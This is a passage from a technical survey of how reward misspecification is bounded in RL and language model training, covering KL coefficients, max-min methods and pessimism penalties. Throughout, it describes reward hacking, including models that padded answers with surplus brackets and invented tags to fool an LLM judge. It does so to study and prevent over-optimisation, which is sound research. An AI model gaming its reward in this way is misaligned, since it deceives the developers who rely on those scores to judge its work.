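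In the three-answer example with a correlation of 0.94, the max-min policy answers B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. Its true return is 0.594, close to the maximum of 0.6. The same policy is best for any lower *r*, so underestimating the correlation does no harm here. But if the designer assumes a correlation above about 0.99, the best policy is to answer C every time, and the true return drops to zero.

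### What the max-min method achieved

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. The max-min policies had better worst-case returns in all five, often by a wide margin. In the traffic simulation, the worst-case return was −268 standard deviations, compared with −19,600 for ORPO. Under the true reward, the max-min policies earned more than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose simulations and less in the other three.

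The reference policy scores zero on this scale, and all five max-min policies had worst-case returns below zero, from −0.10 for the language model to −268 for traffic. None of them was therefore guaranteed to improve on the reference policy. A policy could copy the reference and score zero, so the best possible worst-case return can't be negative, and training must have fallen well short of the optimum.

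Part of the difficulty is estimating how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. Both methods train a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO code trained this network too little, so its policies still visited places where the reference policy never went. The correlation sets no limit on how bad the true reward could be there. In the tomato grid, more training cut these visits from about 2.5 to 0.3 per 10,000, but it also lowered ORPO's true reward from 9.10 to 7.96.

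A second version of the max-min method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This assumption rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But those figures hold only if the proxy uses the right features. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic. The guarantee therefore relies on an assumption about the list of features instead of one about *r*.

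### How the researchers chose *r*

Laidlaw and colleagues chose ORPO's coefficient by true reward, as described earlier, rather than simply measuring *r* and applying the formula in Theorem 5.1. They tried coefficients from 1 down to 0.01 times the proxy's standard deviation, and down to 0.0001 times for the language model. Under the theorem, this range corresponds to correlations from zero to above 0.9999.

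Liu and colleagues applied the formula with values of *r* from 0.1 to 0.9. In the tomato grid, this gave coefficients between 0.021 and 0.05, and ORPO's true reward was below 1 with each of them. The reference policy scored 5.96 in these experiments, and ORPO with a coefficient tuned on the true reward scored 9.10. ORPO's success in this environment therefore depended on that tuning, and the formula with a moderate *r* would have led to reward hacking.

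For their own method, Liu and colleagues say that there is "no principled method" for choosing *r*. They trained a policy for each of several values and say that they kept the one with the best worst-case return. This rule has the advantage of not using the true reward. It led them to choose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomato grid and the language model. These are the full results for the tomato grid:

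| *r* used in training | True reward | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 | 7.79 | −0.72 |
| 0.3 | 7.68 | −0.96 |
| 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.37 |
| 0.5 | 7.38 | −1.21 |
| 0.6 | 6.65 | −1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | −1.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.02 | −2.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | −5.49 |

The chosen value, *r* = 0.4, has the highest true reward but ranks seventh out of nine on worst-case return. The stated rule would have selected 0.2. Even when all the policies are evaluated at the same assumed correlation of 0.4, the policy trained with *r* = 0.1 has a better worst-case return (−1.12) than the policy trained with *r* = 0.4 (−1.37).

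The choice of 0.4 may have an explanation other than tuning on the true reward. The worst-case figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits, and the policy trained with 0.4 spends far less time in them than the one trained with 0.2. If rewards there could be as low as about −300 standard deviations, 0.4 would have the better worst case. But this explanation requires an assumption about how low those rewards can be, which is another bound. The choices for the other three simulations do follow the stated rule. In the glucose simulation, the rule selected 0.9 even though 0.8 earned considerably more true reward.

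A deeper problem is that the rule scores each policy against the value of *r* used to train it. A higher *r* raises the worst-case return of any policy with a positive proxy gain. If training always found the exact optimum, the worst-case return would never fall as *r* rose, and the largest value on the grid would always score best or tie for best. The rule picked smaller values only because training was imperfect. Its choices are therefore results of tuning and reveal little about the actual correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

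The tomato results also show how much the choice of *r* can matter. True reward dropped from 6.65 to 0.16 when *r* went from 0.6 to 0.7, and at 0.9 it was 0.37, far below the reference policy's 5.96. True reward was also only 0.13 at an *r* of 0.1, although in theory a low *r* means a heavy penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, policies trained at 0.1 also did much worse than the reference.

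Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value if nothing is known about *r*, because 0.3 to 0.4 worked well for traffic and tomatoes. Their other results are evidence against this as a general rule. At *r* = 0.4, both the pandemic policy (−19.21 versus −12.01) and the glucose policy (−113,500 versus −79,700) earned less reward than the reference policy.

### Avoiding a fixed value

Designers who have some true-reward labels could estimate *r* with a confidence interval. For those who don't, Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy whose largest regret over a range of possible correlations is smallest. A policy's regret at a given *r* is the difference between its worst-case return and the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve at that *r*.

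Suppose the designer of the three-answer assistant can't tell whether the correlation is 0.94 or 0.995. Nearly always answering B has no regret at 0.94 and a regret of 1.13 standard deviations at 0.995. Always answering C has no regret at 0.995 but a regret of 6.41 at 0.94. Answering C about 16% of the time and B otherwise limits the regret to 0.96 in both cases.

The actual correlation is 0.94, so this compromise lowers the true return from 0.594 to 0.505, still above the reference policy's 0.459. The designer no longer has to commit to one value, but including an overly optimistic one still reduces the true return. Someone must also choose the range of correlations. The method remains a proposal, and it would need accurate occupancy estimates, which were already a weak point in the experiments.

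Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting more information about the reward only when the uncertainty starts to matter. Training begins with a rough proxy and a large angle θ. As long as the next step passes the stopping test, it does no harm under any true reward within the angle, so the developers don't need to know which one is correct. When a step fails the test, they use a more expensive evaluation, such as human feedback, to get a better proxy and a smaller θ. Training then continues from the same point.

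The paper proves that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward after a finite number of evaluations. The proof assumes that every evaluation returns an angle larger than the actual one, and that these angles would shrink towards zero if the evaluations continued. Developers would no longer have to guess a single θ before training, but they would need a reliable upper limit on the angle each time they asked for more information. The paper does not say how to build a source of such limits.

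## KL penalties and budgets in language model training

In most language model development, the coefficient on a KL penalty serves as the misspecification bound. Developers seldom estimate an angle or a correlation between their reward model and what people want.

### The penalised objective and its solution

The penalised objective is the expected proxy reward minus the KL coefficient, β, times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximises it gives each answer *y* the probability

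*p*(*y*) = reference(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) ÷ *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the proxy reward and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof of this result. Taking logarithms of the formula gives *r*(*y*) = β × [ln *p*(*y*) − ln reference(*y*) + ln *Z*]. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from *p*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the policy equals *p*. If a model can't represent *p* exactly, its best policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from *p*.

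Language models produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. In the implementation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, training subtracts β times the change in log-probability at each token and adds the reward model's score at the end. Doubling a token's probability therefore incurs a penalty of 0.69β. An average KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer, so a limit must specify whether it applies per token or per answer.

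### What a coefficient costs in nats

For the assistant with three answers, a β of 0.2 multiplies the reference probabilities of A, B and C by about 7, 20 and 148 before rescaling, which produces the divergence of 0.68 nats given earlier. This is the optimum because increasing the divergence further would add less than 0.2 proxy reward per nat, while the penalty subtracts 0.2 per nat.

The divergence depends on the reference policy as well as on β. This table compares the original assistant with one that gives the overrated answer C only 0.1% of the time and answer B 29.9% of the time.

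| β | KL spent, C at 5% | True return | KL spent, C at 0.1% | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.37 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.48 |

A coefficient of 0.2 is the best of the three for the second assistant but seriously damages the first, even though the proxy scores are identical in both cases.

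For rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, Dymetman gives an exact formula. If the starting model passes the check with probability *a* and the developer wants a pass rate of μ, then

1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] + ln[(1 − *a*)/*a*].

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. The first model ends up with a KL divergence of 1.76 nats from its starting point, and the second with 0.37. A model that already passes 90% of the time needs an infinite β, meaning no training. Dymetman suggests running the verifier on a batch of answers from the starting model to estimate its pass rate, *a*, then computing β from the target. That would be a rare case of an estimated coefficient. But the pass rate is a proxy return, so the estimate doesn't measure how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

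### Aiming at a target divergence

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that models trained with the same KL coefficient β but different random seeds sometimes ended up with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target divergence and let the coefficient vary.

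"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" uses a controller to adjust the KL penalty coefficient, β, during training. At each update, the controller computes the relative error, (current KL − target KL) ÷ target KL, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. If the target is 10 nats and the current KL is 15, the controller clips the relative error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the KL stays at least 20% above the target for 100 updates, β grows about sevenfold.

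A controller that adjusts the KL coefficient to reach a target divergence turns the coefficient into a KL budget, but someone still has to pick the target. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trained models to write in several styles at once, combined a controller with a cut-off. It searched for a starting coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run that ended above 20 nats. The researchers tuned this limit based on earlier output, in which they had noticed that larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking.

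Controllers can also disturb training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), one run used a controller with a starting KL coefficient of 0.05. Its reward began to fall partway through because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. A run with no KL control reached a higher reward and a much larger divergence. Both rewards came from the reward model used in training, so the comparison can't show which model was better.

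### The coefficients on record

The best-documented early choice of a KL coefficient is that of InstructGPT, OpenAI's first family of models trained on human feedback to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) plots human ratings of the trained models against the KL coefficient. Coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. Human ratings are about as close to the true reward as developers can get, but this method is expensive because every candidate value needs its own trained model and round of ratings.

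In Anthropic's 2022 report on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, which they wrote probably had very little effect and might be unnecessary. Their models typically moved less than 100 nats, and even at 100 nats the penalty would be only 0.1. Anthropic was training with almost no KL penalty three years before reasoning models made this common.

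Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to use β times the log-ratio of policy to reference in place of the reward, so β still controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. They used a default β of 0.1, and 0.5 for a summarisation task, and said they had not meaningfully tuned it. Many later projects adopted the 0.1 default.

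*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of its group. GRPO puts the KL divergence in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The paper lists a KL coefficient of 0.04 among its settings without explaining the choice. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) ran one set of trials with the coefficient at 0.04 and another with it at zero.

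These numbers are hard to compare because the rewards have different scales. The original form of GRPO changes the scale from question to question because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is 0.1, a coefficient of 0.04 acts like 0.004 on the original scale. Tuned values also vary widely. *SuperHF* (2023) tried ten coefficients from 0 to 0.4 and got the best score from its test reward model at 0.2, at least ten times the best value for InstructGPT. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) settled on 0.02 and 0.03 because training with those values showed some improvement on a gold reward model.

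KL coefficients have mostly shrunk since 2025 in training for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that 0.0001 worked better than 0.001. *AGPO* (2026) did slightly better with no penalty. Coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 gave scores of 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5% on the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model (2025) says that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics.

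Other recipes leave the penalty out from the start. Dymetman cites two works, including DAPO, a 2025 recipe from Yu and colleagues, for the view that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project reported the same year that a simple recipe with no KL term was enough to increase both scores and response length. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the open-weight models GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

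| Recipe | KL coefficient | Stated reason | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.01 to 0.02 (best range) | Best human ratings | Tuned on human ratings |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 0.001 | Probably has little effect | Assumed |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | None | Assumed; later a default |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | None | Assumed; later a default |
| *SuperHF* | 0.2 (best of ten) | Highest test score | Tuned on a reward model |
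| *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* | 0.02 and 0.03 | Some improvement in gold reward | Tuned on a gold reward model |
| *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* | 0.0001 | Better than 0.001 | Tuned on task performance |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Varies by domain | Domains respond differently | Tuned on task performance |
| *AGPO* | 0 | Best of three | Tuned on task accuracy |
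| DAPO | None | Reasoning models need to move far | Assumed |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | None | A simpler recipe was enough | Tuned on task performance |
| GLM-4.5, Olmo | None for rule-based rewards | Allows larger changes | Reported second-hand |
| Kimi | Kept | Stability | Reported second-hand |

None of these developers derived the KL coefficient from a measurement of reward error. InstructGPT's developers came closest, since their human ratings would at least reveal a policy that had exploited the reward model.

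### What removing the penalty assumes

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and on another 1% of attempts it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The KL-penalised solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so 1 in 31 accepted answers (about 3%) is still wrong, however small β is. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the solution approaches the starting model restricted to accepted answers.

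When the KL penalty is exactly zero, nothing in the objective preserves that ratio. A model that gives only wrong answers that the verifier accepts gets the same perfect score as one that gives only correct answers. The details of the optimiser determine which one training produces. The assumption of limited error therefore depends entirely on the verifier being accurate on every answer that training might reach, including answers the starting model would almost never give.

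In practice, a very small penalty may not preserve the ratio either. Dymetman tested a toy model that was too simple to represent the ideal solution, using 27 possible sequences, nine of them valid. At a β of 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on three valid sequences, and at 0.1 it put 97% on one. If the verifier had accepted that sequence by mistake, the model would have been wrong nearly every time.

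The case for removing the KL penalty is strongest when a program checks the final answer against a known solution. Such a check makes few mistakes, so a policy can change a lot before the reward becomes unreliable, and a penalty mainly slows learning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured the slowdown in small models that had to learn a useful but rarely tried action in puzzle games. Without a penalty, a run had a 50% chance of learning the action when the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with it reached about 35. A strong KL penalty raised the number needed by about half. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computing time needed to run a second model as the reference.

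The argument against removing the KL penalty is that many rewards are less reliable than an exact check. *Gradient Regularization* compares the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one condition, a rule checked each answer, and in the other, a small language model that could see the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

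| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the language model as judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. Models added surplus brackets and invented tags to their answers, and the judge wrongly gave those answers high scores. A developer who dropped the penalty because it wasn't needed with the rule, and then switched to the judge, would have lost nearly everything the model could do.

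Rule-based rewards have weaknesses too. On a harder mathematics set, the same researchers trained a model with a rule and no KL penalty. Its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising slightly. *AGPO* also reports a noticeable decline after hundreds of steps with no penalty, even though zero was its best setting. In *Where to Look* (2026), models learned to move a camera to a target viewpoint. Their success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 15.0% with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and to 9.4% with a weaker penalty of 0.01.

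Developers can also replace the penalty with another bound. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) drops the explicit KL penalty and limits how far the true rewards can be from the proxy rewards for each prompt. The method still measures KL divergence, but only to track how far the policy has drifted and adjust the limit accordingly.

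### When a KL limit protects the true reward

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that how much a KL limit helps depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme reward errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

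If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward within any KL budget above zero. The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of answers scoring above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*. Each of those answers scores more than *t*, so they add about *c* or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as *t* rises, however large *c* is.

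The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average score by about 10 in this way. The probability that a score exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−*t*) in the light-tailed case.

| Score *t* | New probability of exceeding it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

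If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost zero KL divergence from the reference policy earns almost the same true reward as the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though the theorem shows only that the true reward fails to improve. The harm could be greater if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, meaning that the reference policy very occasionally does enormous damage. Applying the same theorem to the damage shows that a policy with a tiny KL divergence could then cause any amount of expected harm.

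Capping the divergence, or steering it to a target as Ziegler and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues describe a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is large, the model can raise it most efficiently within a fixed divergence budget by making the exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip back. They think the true reward would probably end up close to where it started, but they don't prove it. Training might never find such policies, though, because many other kinds of policy also score highly.

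Light-tailed errors are safer because a finite KL budget limits how much the average error can rise. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true return keeps growing as β falls. For example, suppose the true reward and the error follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. At a β of 0.5, the penalised solution raises the average of each by 2, with a KL divergence of 4 nats. At a β of 0.25, it raises each by 4, with a KL divergence of 16 nats. The true reward accounts for half of every proxy gain, so over-optimisation never begins and the developer has no reason to stop at any particular KL divergence.

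Over-optimisation occurs in experiments, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence condition fails. In their example, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Yet among answers with very high proxy scores, the average true reward approaches zero, because large errors on ordinary answers are far more common than outstanding answers. Confirming that a reward model is unbiased and has light-tailed errors therefore does not rule out over-optimisation.

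### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that a chat model generated. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests, which suggests light tails. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

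Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling overrated. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, but the chat model's probability of producing it was about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Favouring the chat model's better answers would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

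These 2024 measurements cover two small reward models, and they measure the reward rather than its error. A light-tailed reward makes heavy-tailed error unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The results are reasonable evidence that heavy tails did not cause over-optimisation in models like these, but they don't give a KL budget for any model.

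A reward with fixed upper and lower limits cannot have a heavy tail, so this failure does not apply to a verifier that awards 0 or 1, although the verifier's score can still be wrong by the full 1. Developers can clip an unbounded reward, but that may introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses beyond the clipping point.

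### Budgets that do not transfer between models

A KL budget that works for one model may fail for another, even with the same task and the same kind of reward. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Some runs had a KL penalty, while others had no reference policy and a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the model's answers are.

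With the entropy bonus and a low learning rate, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting points without immediate collapse, but the 2.8 billion model over-optimised severely at similar KL divergences. With a KL penalty, training remained stable at all three sizes, and the largest model used only a small KL budget. According to Çağatan and Akgün, the results differ because a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas an entropy bonus rewards answers for becoming less likely and does not pull the policy back.

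The middle-sized model was the most fragile, so developers could not have predicted its KL budget by interpolating between the other two. However, each configuration had only one run, and Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that chance could explain part of this pattern. The experiment is stronger evidence against copying a KL limit from one model to another than for any rule relating the limit to model size.

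### Resetting the reference

The reference policy can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Some recipes replace the reference with the current policy at intervals, so that each new stage starts with a KL divergence of zero.

In theory this only weakens the penalty. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*/β) again, so *i* stages produce the same ideal policy as a single stage with a coefficient of β/*i*. Limiting the divergence in each stage therefore doesn't limit the total. For the three-answer assistant, two stages at 0.2 are equivalent to one at 0.1, which has more than three times the divergence of a single stage at 0.2.

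Actual training behaved differently in the *Gradient Regularization* experiments on a 1 billion parameter Pythia model, where resets worked better than any fixed coefficient tested. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
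| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The paper's explanation is that long stages let training settle in flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely alter its reward. The reward model was also more accurate on answers produced there. If that explanation is right, a policy's route matters as well as its distance from the starting model, and a KL budget measures only the distance. With preference data from a different task, however, resets did better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Resets also require choosing the interval between them.

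### Clipping the penalty

During training, developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers. A few answers with extreme log-ratios can make the estimate very noisy, so developers often clip each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a value for the threshold τ, which developers usually set by hand.

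A low clipping threshold reduces the noise but makes the penalty differ from the true KL divergence, and this difference doesn't shrink with more data. Balancing the two effects gives a rule for the share of log-ratios to clip, based on the number of prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the desired confidence. With four answers per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips the most extreme 14% of log-ratios for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000. Tang and colleagues caution that the rule is only a heuristic if developers choose the threshold from the same sample they use for evaluation.

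The rule comes from a bound that holds with a stated confidence, but that confidence concerns sampling error. Misspecification enters the bound through a separate term that does not depend on the threshold τ. This term is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's answers from that distribution. If the error is 0.1 and χ² is 99, the term equals 1, the full range of the reward. Clipping can also weaken the protection against reward hacking, because the penalty stops growing once an answer's log-ratio reaches τ. With a threshold of 10, an answer that has become a billion times more likely gets the same penalty as one that has become 22,000 times more likely.

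## Pessimism penalties and confidence radii

A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference policy in the same way whether the reward model was trained on thousands of similar answers or none. Pessimistic methods penalise answers more when their rewards are more uncertain. They estimate a reward, subtract a multiple of its uncertainty, and optimise the result, known as a lower confidence bound. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.3, and another has 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.3 and 0.6, so a pessimistic system picks the second answer.

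How much a pessimism penalty or confidence radius protects against reward misspecification depends on what its uncertainty estimate measures. Usually it measures how much the estimated reward might change with a different sample of data, but a reward model can also be wrong for reasons that more data would not fix.

### A confidence set from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) work out the uncertainty in a reward model fitted to human comparisons in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features of an answer. They also assume a labeller comparing two answers prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the first answer's true reward minus the second's. Training finds the weights that make the observed labels most likely.

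To see how far these weights can be from the true ones, measure the distance between two sets of weights by the typical difference between the reward gaps they predict for the compared pairs. At the true weights, the differences between the labels and their predicted probabilities average zero. Over *n* comparisons they mostly cancel, and what remains pulls the fit away from the truth with a strength of about √(*d*/*n*). The likelihood resists this pull, because it falls by at least κ/2 times the squared distance as the weights move away. Dividing the pull by κ gives the radius of the confidence set:

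radius = *C* × √[(*d* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (κ²*n*) + ρ*B*²].

The true weights lie within this radius of the fitted weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term accounts for features that the comparisons never tested. *B* is the maximum length of the weight vector, and ρ is a small constant added to the distance measure.

A policy's pessimistic return is its lowest return under any weights in the set. This equals the estimated return minus the radius times a coverage factor, which is large for policies that rely on features that rarely differed between the compared options. For example, a feature that differs in only 1% of the compared pairs has about ten times the coverage factor of one that differs by the same amount in every pair.

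| Term | Origin |
|---|---|
| Number of comparisons, *n* | Data |
| Coverage factor of a given policy | Data, given the features |
| Number of features, *d*, and confidence, 1 − δ | Chosen by the designer |
| Longest possible vector of weights, *B* | Assumed |
| Labelling noise, which determines κ | Assumed |
| Coverage factor of the best policy | Assumed to be limited |
| Constant, *C* | Not specified by the theorem |

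The assumed terms can dominate the result. If *M* is the largest reward gap between two compared answers, κ is 1/(2 + e^*M* + e^(−*M*)). Raising *M* from 2 to 6 makes the first term's contribution to the radius about 43 times larger, and it takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons to bring it back down. (The paper's lemma for pairs sets *M* to *B* times the greatest length of a feature vector. A later theorem uses twice that, which is the safe value, because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either.)

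Under these assumptions, pessimism can greatly reduce a policy's loss. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons, *n*. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, relax the assumption that all labellers are equally reliable. They estimate each labeller's reliability from background information, compute a confidence interval for each answer's reward, and choose the answer, out of N, whose interval has the highest lower limit. The loss again falls as 1/√*n*, but they still assume that the reward is linear in known features.

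### Sampling error and misspecification

The radius shrinks as *n* grows, even if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. It therefore bounds sampling error, but bounds misspecification only if the reward model can represent the true reward.

For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is the number of extra paragraphs in an answer. The true reward is 0 for a brief answer, 1 with one extra paragraph and −1 with four, because the last three are padding. Labellers compare only brief answers with answers that have one extra paragraph, and they prefer the longer one 73% of the time, as the logistic formula predicts for a gap of 1. The fitted weight is then 1 per paragraph, with a 95% interval of about ±4.42/√*n*. The table shows what a pessimistic assistant does with the lower end of that interval.

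| Comparisons | Lower bound, one paragraph | Lower bound, four paragraphs | Assistant's choice | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.11 | −0.42 | Brief | 0 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 2.23 | Four paragraphs | −1 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 3.82 | Four paragraphs | −1 |

Pessimism protects the assistant only while data are scarce. With 20 or more comparisons, the assistant chooses the padded answer, and more data make the lower bound on that answer worse. The coverage factor does not reveal this problem because every comparison tested the model's only feature.

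Adding comparisons between brief answers and four-paragraph ones does not solve the problem. If they make up half the data, the fitted weight settles at about −0.17. The assistant then becomes confident that brief answers are best, although one extra paragraph would be better.

White, Bandy and Portone (2026), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, show the same effect in ordinary curve fitting. They fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 noisy points from a sine curve. The 95% intervals around the line narrowed each time, even though a straight line could not follow the curve.

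Statisticians call the result of such a fit a pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) point out in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that treating it as the true value amounts to assuming that misspecification is as small as the data allow, and that data can set a lower limit on misspecification but not an upper one. In the example, the model fits the second set of comparisons poorly because it wrongly predicts that labellers will prefer brief answers to one-paragraph ones. With the first set alone, the fit is perfect, but the model still overrates the padded answer by 5.

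### Ensembles and variance penalties

The formula for the radius does not apply directly to neural networks, so developers often train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a weight λ times the variance. A larger gold reward model supplied the training labels and scored the results. In some experiments, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

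With best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules also needed a KL coefficient of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and its performance suffered considerably.

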